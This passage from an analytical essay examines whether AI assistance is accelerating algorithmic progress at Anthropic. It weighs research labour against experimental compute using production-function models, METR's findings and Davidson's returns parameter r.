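The required speed-up is much smaller if Anthropic also used more compute for experiments. An AI company divides its chips among final training runs, experiments, producing training data, serving users and its own AI researchers. A training run of 10^26 operations would cost only about 1.4% of what Anthropic spent on computing from July to September 2026, so the company could have greatly increased its experiments without making its largest training runs larger.

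OpenAI's spending followed a similar pattern. Epoch AI estimated that the company spent about $7 billion on compute in 2024, of which about $5 billion went to research and training and $2 billion to serving users. Less than half of the $5 billion went to the final training runs of released models.

Experiments take so much compute because researchers have to train models, usually of several sizes, to find out whether an idea works. If testing one idea takes 1% as much compute as the final run, testing a hundred takes as much as the final run. AI makes it easier to think of ideas and write the code for them, so researchers want to run more tests.

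Tadepalli argues that METR overlooked this. METR ruled out faster growth in training compute as the cause of the acceleration, but a company can increase its experimental compute separately. Tadepalli uses a formula from the AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt, in which the rate of progress in methods is proportional to

L^0.55·E^0.45

Suppose AI makes researchers K times as productive, which multiplies L by K. Each additional chip for experiments then becomes K^0.55 times as valuable. If chips always cost the same, the company should keep adding them until an extra chip is worth what it was before, which happens when E has also grown K-fold. With K = 4, the extra labour alone makes progress 4^0.55 ≈ 2.1 times as fast. With four times the experimental compute as well, progress is four times as fast.

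On a logarithmic scale, labour accounts for 55% of that gain and compute for 45%. Barlark's *Anthropic's Acceleration Had a GPU Budget* (2026), an AI-written summary of Tadepalli's post, applies these shares to METR's 80% and so attributes 44% of the acceleration to AI and 36% to research compute, leaving 20% unexplained.

The assumption of a constant chip price is probably wrong, as Tadepalli accepts, because a company in a hurry has to outbid others for chips or take them from paying customers. But for labour's share of the combined gain to reach 80%, the cost of an additional chip would have to rise about 2.5-fold with every doubling of experimental compute. The interviews also suggest that compute mattered. One Anthropic employee said that people could now "spam 10 ideas" and see which worked, and another described the staff as "now only bottlenecked on ideas & compute, no longer bottlenecked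 on code".

The two ways of dividing the credit are partly answers to different questions. The whole gain can be credited to AI because Anthropic would have had less reason to buy the extra chips without AI help. But AI help would have achieved much less without those chips. The second comparison matters more for anyone who wants to slow AI research, and Tadepalli concludes that it favours limits on research compute.

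### Could progress speed itself up on a fixed number of chips?

The forecasts of a slowdown in compute depended on whether AI labour can replace experiments. The research production function shows what would have to be true. With labour and experimental compute as separate inputs, the growth rate of A, the efficiency of methods, is

(1/A)·dA/dt = θ·A^(−β)·L^λ·E^μ

The exponents λ and μ measure how strongly progress responds to labour and to experiments. Suppose AI does all the research and the number of chips stays fixed. When methods become twice as efficient, the company can run twice as many AI researchers on the same chips, so L is proportional to A. The growth rate is proportional to A^(λ − β), so it rises over time if λ is larger than β and falls if λ is smaller. Each doubling of efficiency takes 2^(β − λ) times as long as the one before.

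If β is 1 and the first doubling takes four months, small differences in λ have large effects:

| λ | Time for each doubling, compared with the last | First five doublings | First ten doublings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 41% longer | 45 months | 25 years |
| 1.0 | The same | 20 months | 40 months |
| 1.2 | 13% shorter | 15 months | 23 months |

Ten doublings make methods about a thousand times as efficient. In the last row, the equation would produce infinitely many doublings within 31 months, so some factor it leaves out would have to limit progress.

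The estimates are closer to the first row. Whitfill and colleagues used a ratio of 0.95 between the combined effect of all research inputs and β. If labour accounts for 55% of that effect, its ratio is 0.52, and progress on a fixed number of chips slows down. Acceleration would require a combined ratio above 1/0.55 = 1.8. But better methods may make AI researchers cleverer as well as more numerous. If useful labour quadruples whenever efficiency doubles, the effective ratio for labour is 2 × 0.52 = 1.04, just above the threshold of 1, and progress slowly accelerates. The evidence is too weak to rule out either result.

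In this equation, enough researchers can make up for any shortage of experiments, which the bottleneck argument denies. Suppose that effective research effort is instead

I = 1/(0.5/L + 0.5/E)

and that L, E and I all start at 1. Ten times as much labour raises I to 1.82 and a hundred times as much raises it to 1.98, but no amount of labour can raise it above 2. With L^0.5·E^0.5, the same increases would give 3.2 and 10. Once effort reaches its ceiling, AI can still improve its methods, but at a falling rate, as each improvement is harder than the last.

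Anthropic's recent progress is some evidence against a ceiling this low. If methods are improving 2.5 to 3 times as fast as before, labour alone could not have caused the speedup under this formula. Either AI labour replaces experiments more easily than the formula allows, or, as Tadepalli believes, Anthropic increased its experimental compute faster than before.

METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. Cotra writes that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation reaches superintelligence within a year. However, Anthropic redacted METR's analysis of bottlenecks, and Tadepalli suggests that experimental compute might not limit Anthropic soon because the company can buy more. METR's finding may therefore be right for a company whose computing budget is growing quickly but provide little evidence about progress with a fixed number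 of chips.

### Do scale-dependent methods weaken the case?

Past rates of improvement may also overstate what AI researchers could do on fixed chips. Forecasters often estimate a quantity that Davidson calls r:

r = growth rate of algorithmic efficiency / growth rate of research inputs

When growth is steady, r equals the ratio of the input exponent to β. In many models, an r above 1 means that AI systems could improve their own methods faster and faster. But companies were enlarging their training runs throughout the period the estimates cover. Scale-dependent methods became more valuable as the runs grew, and analysts counted that gain as algorithmic progress. With a fixed number of chips, the gain would disappear, so the true r is lower than the measured one.

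Davidson accepts the objection but thinks the correction is small, because companies probably compare their new methods with last year's. Larger runs make last year's methods look better too, so the comparison overvalues only the newest methods, and only by the effect of one year's growth in compute.

Even a small correction could change the forecast. In Davidson's invented example, the correction lowers the measured gain from 3.3-fold to 2.5-fold, which reduces both the logarithm of the gain and r by 24%. An r of 1.2 would fall to 0.9, changing the forecast from acceleration to a slowdown, while an r of 2 would fall to 1.5 and still predict acceleration. Davidson wants AI companies to publish the measurements needed to calculate the correction. To get them, the companies would have to train models with new methods at the previous year's scale.

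The correction also leaves out any methods whose advantage appears only in large runs. AI researchers with a fixed number of chips would never discover these methods.
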